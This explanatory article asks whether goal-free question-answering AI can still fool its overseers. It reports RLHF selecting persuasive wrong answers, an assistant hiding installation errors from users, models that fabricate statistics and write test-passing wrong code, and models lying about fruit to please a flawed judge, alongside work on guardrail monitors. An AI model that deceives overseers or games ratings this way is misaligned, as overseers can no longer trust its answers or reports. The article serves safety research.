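# Can question-answering AI without goals still fool the people who oversee it?

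## What are oracles, tools and predictors, and what does it mean to fool an overseer?

In AI safety research, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. Researchers usually contrast it with an agent, which chooses its outputs to bring about outcomes it favours. Many of the field's worst scenarios involve agents, because acquiring resources, avoiding shutdown and hiding information help with almost any goal. Some researchers therefore propose building systems without goals. These systems would calculate, report or estimate, and people would decide what to do with the results.

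That arrangement depends heavily on the people, who have to read each answer and judge whether to rely on it. Every source of advice is sometimes wrong, through thin data or bad luck, and users can allow for that. A wrong answer is harder to handle when its wording or form makes the reader likely to accept it. Can a system without goals produce such answers, and how much does removing the goals reduce the danger?

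### Agents and the alternatives to them

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), an overview from the research organisation LawZero, divides agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails, query databases and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal, and to favour behaviour that leads to it, as a chess engine prefers winning to losing. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. A system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three, and the LawZero group expects that removing any one of them takes away much of the risk. For example, an intelligent system with goals but no affordances cannot affect the world, and one with many affordances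 but no goals has no reason to push the world in any particular direction.

Goal-directedness is the hardest of the three to define. Fornasiere and colleagues illustrate it with a classifier, a program that sorts items into classes. They count the program as having no preference if it is trained only to give accurate probabilities, but as having one if the developer makes one class count double. "Preference" here means an asymmetry that comes from the designer's choices and has no basis in the data, so even a system that nobody would think of as an agent can be slightly goal-directed. The products that companies now sell as AI agents are at the other end of the scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI agents as systems designed to pursue goals, often ones that a user states in plain language, with tools such as a web browser and a memory. For example, an assistant might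 search the web for a pair of shoes and then buy them.

The word "oracle" describes how a system can affect the outside world, whether or not it has goals. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) uses it for a system that only answers questions and so influences the world only through its user. A chatbot with no access to the web, files or other programs fits this definition. Armstrong and O'Rorke's *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) deliberately assumes the worst about the oracle's goals and models it as a reward-maximising agent that gets its highest reward for escaping confinement. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) makes a similar point about deployed software. The caller sends a query and gets a response, but in between the system may have split the query into sub-goals, revised its plan several times and edited files.

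A tool AI computes and displays information or plans and leaves people to act on them. Holden Karnofsky used the Google Maps route planner as the model in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a 2012 critique of an AI safety organisation. The planner scores several routes on factors such as distance and traffic and shows the best one, which the driver can take or ignore. According to Karnofsky, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. An agent then takes that action, whereas a tool summarises the calculation for a person. Karnofsky concluded that a tool has no reason to trick its user, which Stuart Armstrong disputed in *Tools versus agents*.

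A predictor is a system trained to assign probabilities. Some predictors assign them to statements about the world, as when a weather forecaster's model puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70%. A text model assigns them to the next piece of text. These are different quantities, so the probability that a bridge is safe may be low while the probability that a consultant will write "the bridge is safe" is high. Either kind of predictor can describe agents without being one, much as a pollster can forecast that a candidate will lie. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole design on the difference between honestly predicting what agents do and being an agent that makes predictions to influence events.

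The four terms overlap. The same chatbot can be a predictor because of how it was trained, an oracle because of its interface and a tool because of how people use it, and still have some degree of agency.

### How developers train a system to answer

Training usually starts with prediction. In this stage, pre-training, developers feed a neural network an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and have it guess each next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The network gives every possible token a probability. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, so that the token that really came next would have received a higher one. In symbols, training reduces the average of

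$$-\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. The penalty is near zero when the network gave the actual token a probability near one, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Truth does not appear in the formula, and it affects the result only through its effect on what people wrote. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The product is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows what one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, did with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then ran on through the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and a remark about the Gregorian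 calendar.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a standard way to turn a base model into something people want to consult. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first continue the next-token training on carefully written questions and answers, so that the model picks up the format. They then collect comparisons: people look at different answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that reproduces those choices. In the usual version, due to Bradley and Terry, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

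$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of two points predicts that A wins about 88% of the time. In the last step the answering model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. Developers also penalise the model for drifting too far from its earlier self, because, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, too much optimisation can produce nonsense that the reward model still scores highly. After post-training of this sort, another model, Tülu 3 405B, dealt with the 2006 question in two short sentences.

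RLHF developed around requests that have no correct answer. Lambert's example is a pair of short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which can be compared on little except which one people like. But developers also use RLHF for questions that do have a correct answer, and there they use the labeller's opinion as a substitute for the truth. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective". *Deep Learning for Physicists* notes that labellers may mark down a correct answer because they cannot follow it, and may mark up a wrong answer because it looks convincing. For mathematics and code, developers can often avoid relying on labellers by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check, but no such check exists for whether a structure will still be standing in forty years.

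RLHF is one kind of approval training, which here means any training that makes answers more likely because an overseer, or a model of one, rated them highly.

### Three routes to the same wrong answer

An overseer is a person or mechanism that judges a system's answers. Labellers and reward models do this during training, where their judgements shape the system. A customer reading the final answer does it during use, where the judgement determines whether anyone acts on the answer. A system fools an overseer when the overseer accepts a wrong answer because of features that training or imitation put in it, whether or not the system or anyone else intended this.

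Suppose a county engineer gives a system the drawings for a steel footbridge and asks whether the design is safe. The bridge will easily carry any crowd that fits on it, but footsteps will flex one welded joint thousands of times a day, and after about ten years the joint will crack from fatigue. The system answers "yes" and summarizes the load calculations. The engineer checks the calculations, finds them correct and approves the design.

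Approval training is one way to get this "yes". During training, reviewers graded thousands of structural reports. They could check load calculations in minutes, but they had no practical way to check fatigue life, which takes either a specialist's analysis or a ten-year wait. They gave high marks to clear reports with correct arithmetic and lower marks to reports that raised doubts about fatigue, which looked evasive. Training made the system more likely to write the first kind, and it now does. This explanation does not require the system to represent the engineer or what the engineer will come to believe.

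A base model that was never graded can give the same answer by imitation. The engineer's question resembles the opening of a consultant's report to a client, and most such reports in the training text conclude that the design meets the requirements. Most of the consultants who wrote this believed it, but a few were hiding a defect to keep a contract. If the prompt includes emails about a missed deadline and a quarrel with an inspector, the most likely continuation may be what one of those few would write. This is imitated deception, which is misleading text that a predictor produces because people in that context would write it. Fornasiere and colleagues trace the problem to the source of the training text. People write to persuade, entertain or coordinate, so a predictor that learns from their writing learns how they pursue those purposes along with the facts.

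On the remaining route, the system has an aim. Suppose earlier training rewarded finished projects and left the system favouring outcomes in which bridges get built. Its internal states register the fatigue problem, but it outputs "yes" because the engineer's false belief leads to construction. This is deliberate deception, which means producing a false belief in someone because doing so serves an aim of the system. Theorists dispute the exact definition, and nobody can infer an aim from a single answer, such as one wrong "yes" about a footbridge. Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for a statistical pattern instead, in which the system reliably reaches an outcome that behaviour without an aim would almost never reach. Hundreds of wrong answers that all favoured construction would be enough evidence of an aim.

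The three replies could match word for word, but different things would change them. If the reviewers had been able to test for fatigue, training would have favoured a different report and the first system would probably have flagged the joint. The base model's answer might flip if the same drawings appeared under the heading of an accident inquiry, even though the steel was the same. The system with an aim should tell the truth about the joint once the false answer stops helping to get bridges built. If the drawings had listed the wrong grade of steel, any of these systems might have answered "yes" by mistake, and that would not count as fooling an overseer.

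Real products, including ordinary chatbots, mix these training histories. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) write that current general-purpose systems learn mainly from being trained to predict how truncated texts continue and to give answers that human labellers will like.

The phrase "without goals" may also not fit every oracle. Fornasiere and colleagues hold that reinforcement learning from human feedback can easily make a text model goal-directed, and Bengio and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, say that imitating people and optimising for user approval can both produce agency that nobody specified. If they are right, an approval-trained oracle is already somewhat goal-directed, and the first route overlaps with the third. Still, a habit of writing reassuring reports is very different from a plan to get bridges built, and a system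 could have the habit with very little of the plan.

### When the answer goes to another machine

These distinctions matter in practice because researchers want to use question-answering systems to police agents. A guardrail here is a check on an agent's proposed action before it is carried out. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to deploy a software patch. Before this or any other consequential action goes ahead, a predictor without goals of its own estimates the likely benefits and harms, and how uncertain they are. The predictor is Scientist AI, LawZero's design for a system that neither imitates people nor seeks their approval. Fornasiere and colleagues list questions such a guardrail might have to answer, including whether running a given piece of code poses a security risk and whether steering left will keep a car from hitting a child.

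Bengio and colleagues define the 2026 version of the check precisely. The predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm if the system takes the action and if it abstains. It converts each probability $p$ to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the system withholds the action if the log-odds for acting exceed those for abstaining by more than a set threshold. If the estimates are 1% for acting and 0.1% for abstaining, the difference is about 2.3, so the system withholds the action at a threshold of 2. If the predictor wrongly estimates the risk of acting at 0.1% as well, the difference is zero and the system takes the action.

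In the bridge case, the county engineer might hand the whole project to an agent that commissions designs, queries the guardrail and orders the steel. A wrong "yes" from the guardrail would then release the order, possibly without anyone reading the answer first. The agent's safety depends on the answers it gets, whatever causes a bad one. The designers also cannot keep the guardrail simple enough for people to check its work easily. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues require it to be at least as capable as the agent it guards, because otherwise the agent could find ways around it. Whoever oversees the guardrail may therefore have to judge answers from a system more capable than they are, which researchers call the problem of scalable oversight.

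## Why can training on approval favour persuasive wrong answers in a system without goals?

Overseers who cannot fully check an answer still have to rate it, and approval training uses the rating whether or not the answer was right. This makes it important to distinguish correctness, the overseer's rating and the reward model's score. Correctness depends on the facts, such as whether the footbridge's welded joint will crack. The overseer's rating reflects what a person thought of the report in the time available. The reward model's score is a network's estimate of what such a person would think.

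The training data contain nothing about correctness. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the usual method treats disagreement between raters as noise around one fixed preference. With enough comparisons the noise averages out, but a mistake that most raters share does not. Ratings can also change while the behaviour stays the same. In a study reported in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), priming people with different beliefs about a system's abilities changed which of its behaviours they preferred.

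If a reward model overrates confident summaries that people would mark down, developers can discover the error by asking people again, and more comparisons will help correct the model. More comparisons don't help when people themselves overrate confident summaries, because the extra data only gives a more precise estimate of their mistaken judgement.

Selection by rating or by score does not require the system to plan, remember earlier rounds or model the overseer, because the training algorithm does all the comparing outside the system. Similarly, if a grower keeps seed only from the reddest tomatoes, later crops get redder whether or not they taste any better. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* states that training selects a pattern in a network to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that causes its selection. Such a pattern can be as simple as a tendency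 to close every bracket.

### A worked example

Suppose a generator gives correct answers 60% of the time, plainly wrong answers 35% of the time and polished wrong answers 5% of the time. Overseers approve 80% of the correct answers, 30% of the plainly wrong ones and 90% of the polished wrong ones. These numbers are invented. In each round, training multiplies the share of each type by its approval rate and rescales the shares to add up to 100%. After $n$ rounds, a type with starting share $p_i$ and approval rate $a_i$ has the share

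$$\frac{p_i\,a_i^{\,n}}{\sum_j p_j\,a_j^{\,n}}.$$

| Round | Correct | Plainly wrong | Polished wrong | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 35% | 5% | 63% |
| 1 | 76% | 17% | 7% | 72% |
| 4 | 87% | 1% | 12% | 81% |
| 10 | 79% | 0% | 21% | 82% |
| 22 | 47% | 0% | 53% | 85% |
| 40 | 10% | 0% | 90% | 89% |

The share of correct answers grows as long as their approval rate, 80%, is above the average. The average starts low because so many answers are plainly wrong, and as those disappear, the shares of correct answers and polished wrong answers both rise. By round 4 the plainly wrong answers are almost gone, the average has passed 80%, and the share of correct answers begins to fall. The ratio of polished wrong answers to correct ones is $\frac{1}{12}\times 1.125^n$, which grows from the first round and passes 1 between rounds 21 and 22.

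Training removes the mistakes that overseers catch easily and leaves the polished ones they tend to miss. Polished errors make up one in eight errors at the start and more than nine in ten by round 4. A developer who watched only the approval rate would see nothing wrong, because average approval never falls under this kind of reweighting. Checking whether the answers are true at rounds 0, 2 and 4 would also be reassuring, since correctness improves each time.

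*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proved a closely related result about answers that endorse a user's stated belief. Whether training makes these answers more or less common depends on the covariance, in the untrained model's answers, between endorsing the belief and earning a high learned reward. To a first approximation, it depends on whether endorsing answers have a higher average reward than the rest. The same comparison explains the reversal in the table. At round 0, correct answers have an approval rate of 80% and wrong answers average about 38%. By round 4, wrong answers average 85% and are approved more often than correct ones. Comparing approval rates only in the untrained model would therefore have predicted the early gain but not the later loss.

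Real training does not proceed in neat rounds, but it resembles them more closely than it seems to. When developers penalise drift from the earlier model with strength $\beta$, the best achievable model multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward. If $r$ is the logarithm of the approval rate, a penalty of strength $1/n$ gives exactly the shares in round $n$. A strong penalty therefore has the effect of stopping training early, perhaps near round 4, where it does a lot of good, but the approval column does not show where to stop.

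In this example, the kind of answer that overseers approve more often eventually dominates, and the size of the gap between the approval rates determines how long that takes. If overseers approved polished errors only 70% of the time instead of 90%, correct answers would reach 98% by round 10 and keep rising. At exactly 80%, correct answers would level off at about 92%. At 81%, polished errors would still overtake them, but only after about 200 rounds. With approval at 90%, making polished errors ten times rarer at the start only delays that point from round 22 to round 41. If the generator never produced polished errors, this simple process could not amplify them, although a real network can also arrive at new kinds of answer by small steps.

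Overseers can prefer an error to the truth because correct answers often contain doubts, exceptions and bad news. The reviewers who marked down reports for mentioning fatigue were penalising the correct ones, so they approved wrong reports more often than correct ones.

Selection can favour persuasive wrong answers even without training. Suppose 60% of a generator's answers are correct, 5% are polished errors and the rest are other errors. The generator writes several answers to each question, a reward model scores polished errors highest and correct answers next, and the user sees only the top-scoring answer. With three answers to choose from, the share of correct answers the user sees rises from 60% to 81%. But with fourteen, the user sees a polished error more than half the time.

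### Overseers who see only part of what happened

The example assumes that overseers tend to approve polished errors. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, showed mathematically that a similar failure can occur when overseers judge reasonably but see only part of what happened. Earlier theory had assumed that overseers see everything. Under that assumption, unlimited comparisons would reveal their values well enough to train the best possible system.

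In the model, $s$ is everything that happened, $G(s)$ is its true value to the overseer and $O(s)$ is the part she observes. She forms a belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$ about what might have happened and rates what she saw by its expected value:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\,G(s').$$

Ordinary RLHF treats her as if she had seen everything, so with unlimited comparisons it learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ and mistakes it for $G$. Let $J$ be a system's average true value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average value as it looks to her. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which she overestimates and $E^-$ the average amount by which she underestimates. Then

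$$J_{\text{obs}}-J = E^+ - E^-.$$

If the system with the highest true value $J$ and the one with the highest apparent value $J_{\text{obs}}$ are each not best on the other measure, moving from the first to the second raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the left side grows. The right side can grow only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls. Lang and colleagues call a rise in both overestimation and apparent value "deceptive inflation", and a fall in both underestimation and true value "overjustification". They prove that at least one of these must occur.

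Lang and colleagues' example of inflation is an assistant that installs software and can add a command option that discards error messages. With invented numbers, say a failed installation scores −5, hiding the failure takes off 1 more point, and leaving the machine alone scores 0. The user rates a visible error −5. An empty log could mean a hidden failure or no attempt at all, and a user who gives the hidden failure a 20% chance rates the log at $0.2\times(-6)=-1.2$. Training then favours hiding errors. A sufficiently suspicious user would reverse this, but suspicion can lead to a different problem. In the paper's other example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and the assistant can turn on detailed logging that the user dislikes reading. If the user distrusts silence enough, training favours the long log, which is overjustification. Lang and colleagues compare this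 to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done.

The word "deceptive" in the first label does not imply intent. Lang and colleagues take it from a definition that requires false beliefs and the pursuit of some outcome other than truth. A rise in the training objective is enough to meet the second requirement, and the proof does not refer to what the system represents.

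The theorem also fits the table if approval rates are treated as the overseers' confidence that an answer is right. A system that always answers correctly has a true value of 1 and an apparent value of 0.8. One that gives only polished errors has a true value of 0 and an apparent value of 0.9. Both failures occur at once, although "overjustification" is an odd name here, since underestimation disappears only because there are no correct answers left to underestimate.

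The theorem requires that what happened fully determines what the overseer sees, and that her choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula applied to her expected values. Her beliefs must also not account for how training shaped the system. If she knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly, the gap between apparent and true value would vanish. The result applies to the end point of training with unlimited data. It gives no minimum size for the error, so even a tiny amount of inflation satisfies the definition.

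Lang and colleagues considered whether RLHF could correct for what the overseer cannot see if the learning algorithm knew her beliefs exactly. Even then, two sets of values can lead her to make identical choices if the differences between them cancel out under every belief she forms. In the first installation example, the log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages, so the algorithm can learn only an average value for the two cases from her choices. In the logging example, her choices do determine her values. In a small simulation, a version of RLHF that took her beliefs into account found the best behaviour in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF missed it, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of the three to luck. They also proved that, where no ambiguity remains, small mistakes about her beliefs cause only small mistakes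 about her values.

Later work has clarified these requirements but not removed them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) shows that the ambiguity disappears when the overseer's possible beliefs cover, in a linear-algebra sense, every combination of relevant features that can occur. It also acknowledges that nobody can model human beliefs precisely, or even list the features that people care about. *RLHS* (2025) addresses a related problem, in which people misjudge what will happen after a conversation ends, and proposes collecting their feedback after a simulation has shown them the consequences. That would help the county engineer if the simulation included metal fatigue. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies the reverse case, where the learning system sees only text and clicks, not the user's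 beliefs and goals.

### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

An informal version of this argument appeared in 2012, in a dispute about tool AI. The design at issue was a year older. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in an exchange of emails between Holden Karnofsky and the programmer Jaan Tallinn, discussed a few lines of pseudocode that Karnofsky had written to show how a very capable tool might work. In words, the program does the following:

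1. Turn the user's request into a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes.
2. For each possible action, predict the outcome from a fixed body of data.
3. Score each predicted outcome and keep the action with the highest score.
4. Report that action, with displays of its predicted effects at different times and under different assumptions.

The first three steps search hard for a good plan, but the fourth does not search. The program never compares two descriptions of the plan to pick the one that will have more effect on the reader. Karnofsky therefore argued that a tool has no reason to trick its user, although it can misunderstand a request and rank the wrong plan first. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a 2012 reposting of this part of the critique, he calls it a category error to describe such a program as "wanting" anything.

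Precedent also supported Karnofsky's argument, since almost all existing software either works this way or can easily be set up to. For example, Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, could display its candidate answers with their scores instead of speaking one aloud. The objection that a tool would take dangerous actions to gather data did not apply, because the data are fixed and the program can only display a suggestion to collect more. Karnofsky thought the danger came from greedy or malicious users, who would get whatever they asked for.

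In a comment thread with Yudkowsky, Karnofsky also proposed a development method. A fixed routine, not driven by any utility function, would print the plan in readable form, and another would answer questions about its effects. Developers would study the plan, adjust the program if the plan looked destructive, and repeat until it looked safe and desirable. A catastrophic plan would appear on a screen before anyone carried it out. Karnofsky pointed out that nobody could follow a printout of Google Maps' internal calculations, yet the map lets people use and check the results.

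Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute that Karnofsky had criticised, responded in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). Much of the reply concerns the reporting step. Someone who asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a pawn move gets a search tree of billions of positions. Someone who asks why a DNA sequence will produce a cure for cancer may get an explanation that no human can verify. After enough such answers, the designers will require plans to be understandable. The program then needs a criterion for choosing between possible explanations.

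Yudkowsky considered several criteria the program might use to choose its explanations. If it favours explanations that give the user accurate beliefs, it might tell a patient who wants the cheapest way to be rid of a disease that death is certain and near. In this example, which came from a commenter, the answer is not false, because the patient despairs and commits suicide, which also ends the disease at no cost. If the criterion is how good the final outcome is, the program might say something false because acting on it leads to an outcome that scores well. If the criterion is the user's happiness, the program will be under pressure to persuade the user to take drugs. Yudkowsky did not claim that any one of these failures was certain.

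Yudkowsky doubted that a fixed printing routine could translate alien plans into human terms without reasoning about what people will understand, but called the possibility "not unthinkable". Every plan also has far too many effects to list. Two plans for getting a grandmother out of a burning house might differ in whether her music collection survives, and the program's output will include this difference only if something in the program marks the music as important. Yudkowsky accepted in a comment beneath Karnofsky's original essay that tools might be somewhat safer than agents, but he held that a system built on the wrong mathematics will go wrong whether it is called a tool or an agent.

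Karnofsky continued to think that good interfaces could make complicated software understandable. Yudkowsky replied that the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, had blended 107 algorithms, and that nobody would easily work out why it recommended a film. By 2016 Karnofsky had partly changed position. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, written for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky says that deep learning and reinforcement learning seem to make transparent algorithms extremely hard to achieve, and that reinforcement learning may make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. Karnofsky still thought the tool approach had some potential.

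### Which parts of the reply need a planner?

The point about criteria holds even without the powerful planner Yudkowsky was imagining, which models the user and searches through possible explanations. Any process that keeps answers because of their effect on the user's beliefs or mood will keep misleading answers that have that effect. In the worked example, that process is multiplication.

Karnofsky's argument that a tool won't trick its users also remains valid, but it assumes that nothing optimises the tool's report, which isn't true of a chatbot trained with RLHF. The reward model scores the finished answer, including its wording, so training optimises the report itself. A better comparison than Karnofsky's Google Maps would be a route planner whose developers had spent years adjusting the map display to maximise drivers' satisfaction.

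Karnofsky's development method has a mild form of the same problem. Developers who adjust a program until its plans look safe are selecting for plans that look safe, whether or not they are. They might go through a dozen rounds by hand, which applies far less selection pressure than a training run, and they could learn a lot about the program along the way. But if some harmful plans look better than good ones, the developers could still choose them, even if the program prints its plans accurately.

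Other parts of Yudkowsky's reply do need a planner, or something close to one. A system would learn to give the fatal prognosis through blind selection only if the generator had tried it on patients during training and the trainers had then recorded the deaths as successes. RLHF raters usually judge an answer immediately. A planner could find the same answer on its first attempt by predicting how the patient would react, and could also invent a lie that exploits one engineer's blind spot, whereas blind selection favours whatever worked on the overseers in general.

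What training favours also depends on how much of a conversation each rating covers. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists, among the ways oracles could go wrong, answers that manipulate users into asking easy and useless questions. Rating each answer separately cannot favour this manipulation, because the difficulty of the next question does not affect the current score, but rating whole conversations could favour it, even without any planning by the system. Designers can therefore limit what blind selection produces by limiting what the ratings cover, though this would not reliably restrain a planner that already had its own aims.

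A system that earns reward without thinking about it may start to aim at reward as training continues. In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reasoning that aims at reward more likely to prevail over behaviour that earns reward without any thought of it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives some evidence of such a shift in a real system. A model's beliefs about what its grader rewarded affected its willingness to lie much more late in reinforcement learning than early on.

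## What have experiments with approval-trained models found?

If approval training favours persuasive errors, approval should rise faster than correctness on questions that overseers struggle to check. Testing this requires questions whose right answers the experimenters know and the overseers don't. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment with reading comprehension and programming problems. For each problem, their systems wrote one response and did nothing else.

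### Readers with three minutes, programmers with ten

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of passages that average about 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues cut each question to two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The programming problems came from the APPS benchmark. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average.

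Wen and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Deepseek-Coder-7B, first to imitate good answers and then with RLHF. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about the same kind of question and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two chatbots and pick the better one. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Human judges in a pilot had mostly written two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This crude rule agreed with human verdicts almost as well as the humans agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

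Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write tests and run the code. All the judges earned more money for correct verdicts, and they did not know whether the model had produced an answer before or after RLHF.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
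|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

RLHF barely improved the models' correctness. In the Chatbot Arena version, correctness fell by 1.8 points while approval rose by 9.4. The false-positive rate in the last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in which questions it missed cannot explain the rise in that rate. After RLHF, judges in the first row were wrong on 58.5% of two-option questions, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

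Carelessness doesn't explain this. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and tested them slightly more. When Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

Before RLHF, a wrong argument might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other. Afterwards, the arguments were consistent and their fabrications were harder to spot. One used made-up statistics to support a wrong answer about open-access journals, and the judge cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. Wrong programs typically failed the first test a judge wrote before RLHF, but afterwards they often passed all three to five, even though those tests were not used in training. The later programs also had fewer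 helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges found it harder to locate mistakes by reading the code.

Wen and colleagues then tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Earlier researchers had used one to catch bad programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, with a score of 99.3% where guessing gives 50%. A similar probe did little better than guessing on the RLHF programs. This could mean that nothing inside the model marked the programs as sabotage, or that the probe was too weak.

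### The reward model that never saw the story

Other researchers later set out to build on the reading experiment and found serious problems in its code. During RLHF, the reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story, so it could score how convincing an argument sounded but couldn't check it against the story. The answering model received only the first 482 tokens of the story. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to compare the full and shortened versions, and it classified between 86% and 89% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer. Only the human judges at the end received the story in full.

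In a rerun of the original code, the reward again rose and accuracy again fell slightly. The trained model also picked the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. It usually had no way to work out the answer, so it learned to pick one letter and argue for it.

The researchers then gave the full story to both models. They also replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, which could process a text that long, had the model reason before choosing, and gave the reward model a more careful prompt that distinguished real quotations from invented ones. With these changes, the reward hacking disappeared, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF as the reward increased.

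Because this changed several things at once, the researchers ran another version with the new model and prompts but with the text missing, as before. Accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so by their definition there was no reward hacking in this version either. Access to the story therefore explains the gain in accuracy, while the newer model or the better prompts explain why accuracy stopped declining. The researchers did not test which, partly because their time and computing budget were limited.

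None of this work repeated the human study, which is a large gap because Wen and colleagues' main finding was about how often people accept wrong answers, and a model's arguments can become more convincing while its accuracy stays at chance. The reruns also covered only the Chatbot Arena reward, although the other reward for the reading task had the same blind spot, and nobody retrained the programming models. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were too long for the model's input and lost their endings, and a 384-token limit on each program may have encouraged dense code. The critics thought these faults might contribute to the programming result but would be somewhat surprised if they explained most of it.

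Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were deliberate, meant to simulate overseers who lack the time to check a long article. They said they had never prompted the models to deceive people or rewarded them for doing so. They added that truncation is common in popular reinforcement learning software, even if the richest laboratories can avoid it. The critics answered that the paper had presented its method as a standard pipeline and had mentioned neither limitation. Earlier experiments had also withheld the text from judges, but had given them help, such as a debate between two models or a tool that verified quotations.

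The reanalysis undermines one reading of the paper, that ordinary RLHF produces this effect even when the reward model and the answering model have the information they need. It does not refute the selection mechanism, and it shows a condition under which that mechanism operates. Without the story, the reward model cannot favour correct answers and the answering model cannot reliably give them, so persuasiveness was almost the only thing left to select. Once both models had the story, correct answers were available and earned more reward, and the answering model learned to give them.

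In one of these versions neither the answerer nor the reward model could reach the truth, and in the other both could, so neither version tests the most worrying case, in which the answerer can reach the truth but its overseer cannot. For example, the reviewers of the footbridge reports cannot check fatigue life, but a capable system could calculate it. Overseers will often be in this position when the system is more capable than they are.

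### Answerers who could have told the truth

In work from the summer of 2023, Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues gave the answering model all the information it needed but made the judge reliably wrong about one subject, fruit. They had GPT-4 add passages and questions about fruit to a reading-comprehension dataset of short passages, then trained a judge with the fruit labels reversed. This judge rated ordinary answers sensibly but rated true statements about fruit as false and false ones as true. Several language models then learned from its verdicts, some through reinforcement learning and some by imitating the answers it accepted. All of these models only answered questions about a passage they were given.

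The models learned to give false answers about fruit. Larger models needed fewer fruit questions to learn where the judge went wrong, and were better at limiting their false answers to fruit. When every training question was about fruit, the models began giving false answers on other subjects too. GPT-3.5 Turbo then answered truthfully only 13% of the time on a test in which half the questions had nothing to do with fruit. Showing it two truthful answers on unrelated topics just before each question raised this to 27%. Doing the same with Llama-2-7B raised its score from 15% to 48%, so training had not erased the ability to answer correctly.

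Some of the false answers depended on a correct reading of the passage. The trained GPT-3.5 answered that apples were known for high potassium when the text said they were low in it, and that they were not a good source when the text said they were high in it. Hofstätter and colleagues call this lying, because the model's statement differs from what its behaviour shows it took in. The model also insisted that apples were square when a user asked whether it was sure, although its training had included no follow-up questions.

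It is much less clear whether this amounts to deliberate deception. Hofstätter and colleagues drew the lying examples from individual conversations and argued for intent only informally, reasoning that the models had been trained to be judged truthful. A learned rule such as "contradict the passage if it concerns fruit" would produce the same answers. The judge was also an extreme case, since it was systematically wrong about an entire subject and a correct answer about fruit could hardly ever win. Real overseers have vaguer blind spots and penalise the truth only some of the time.

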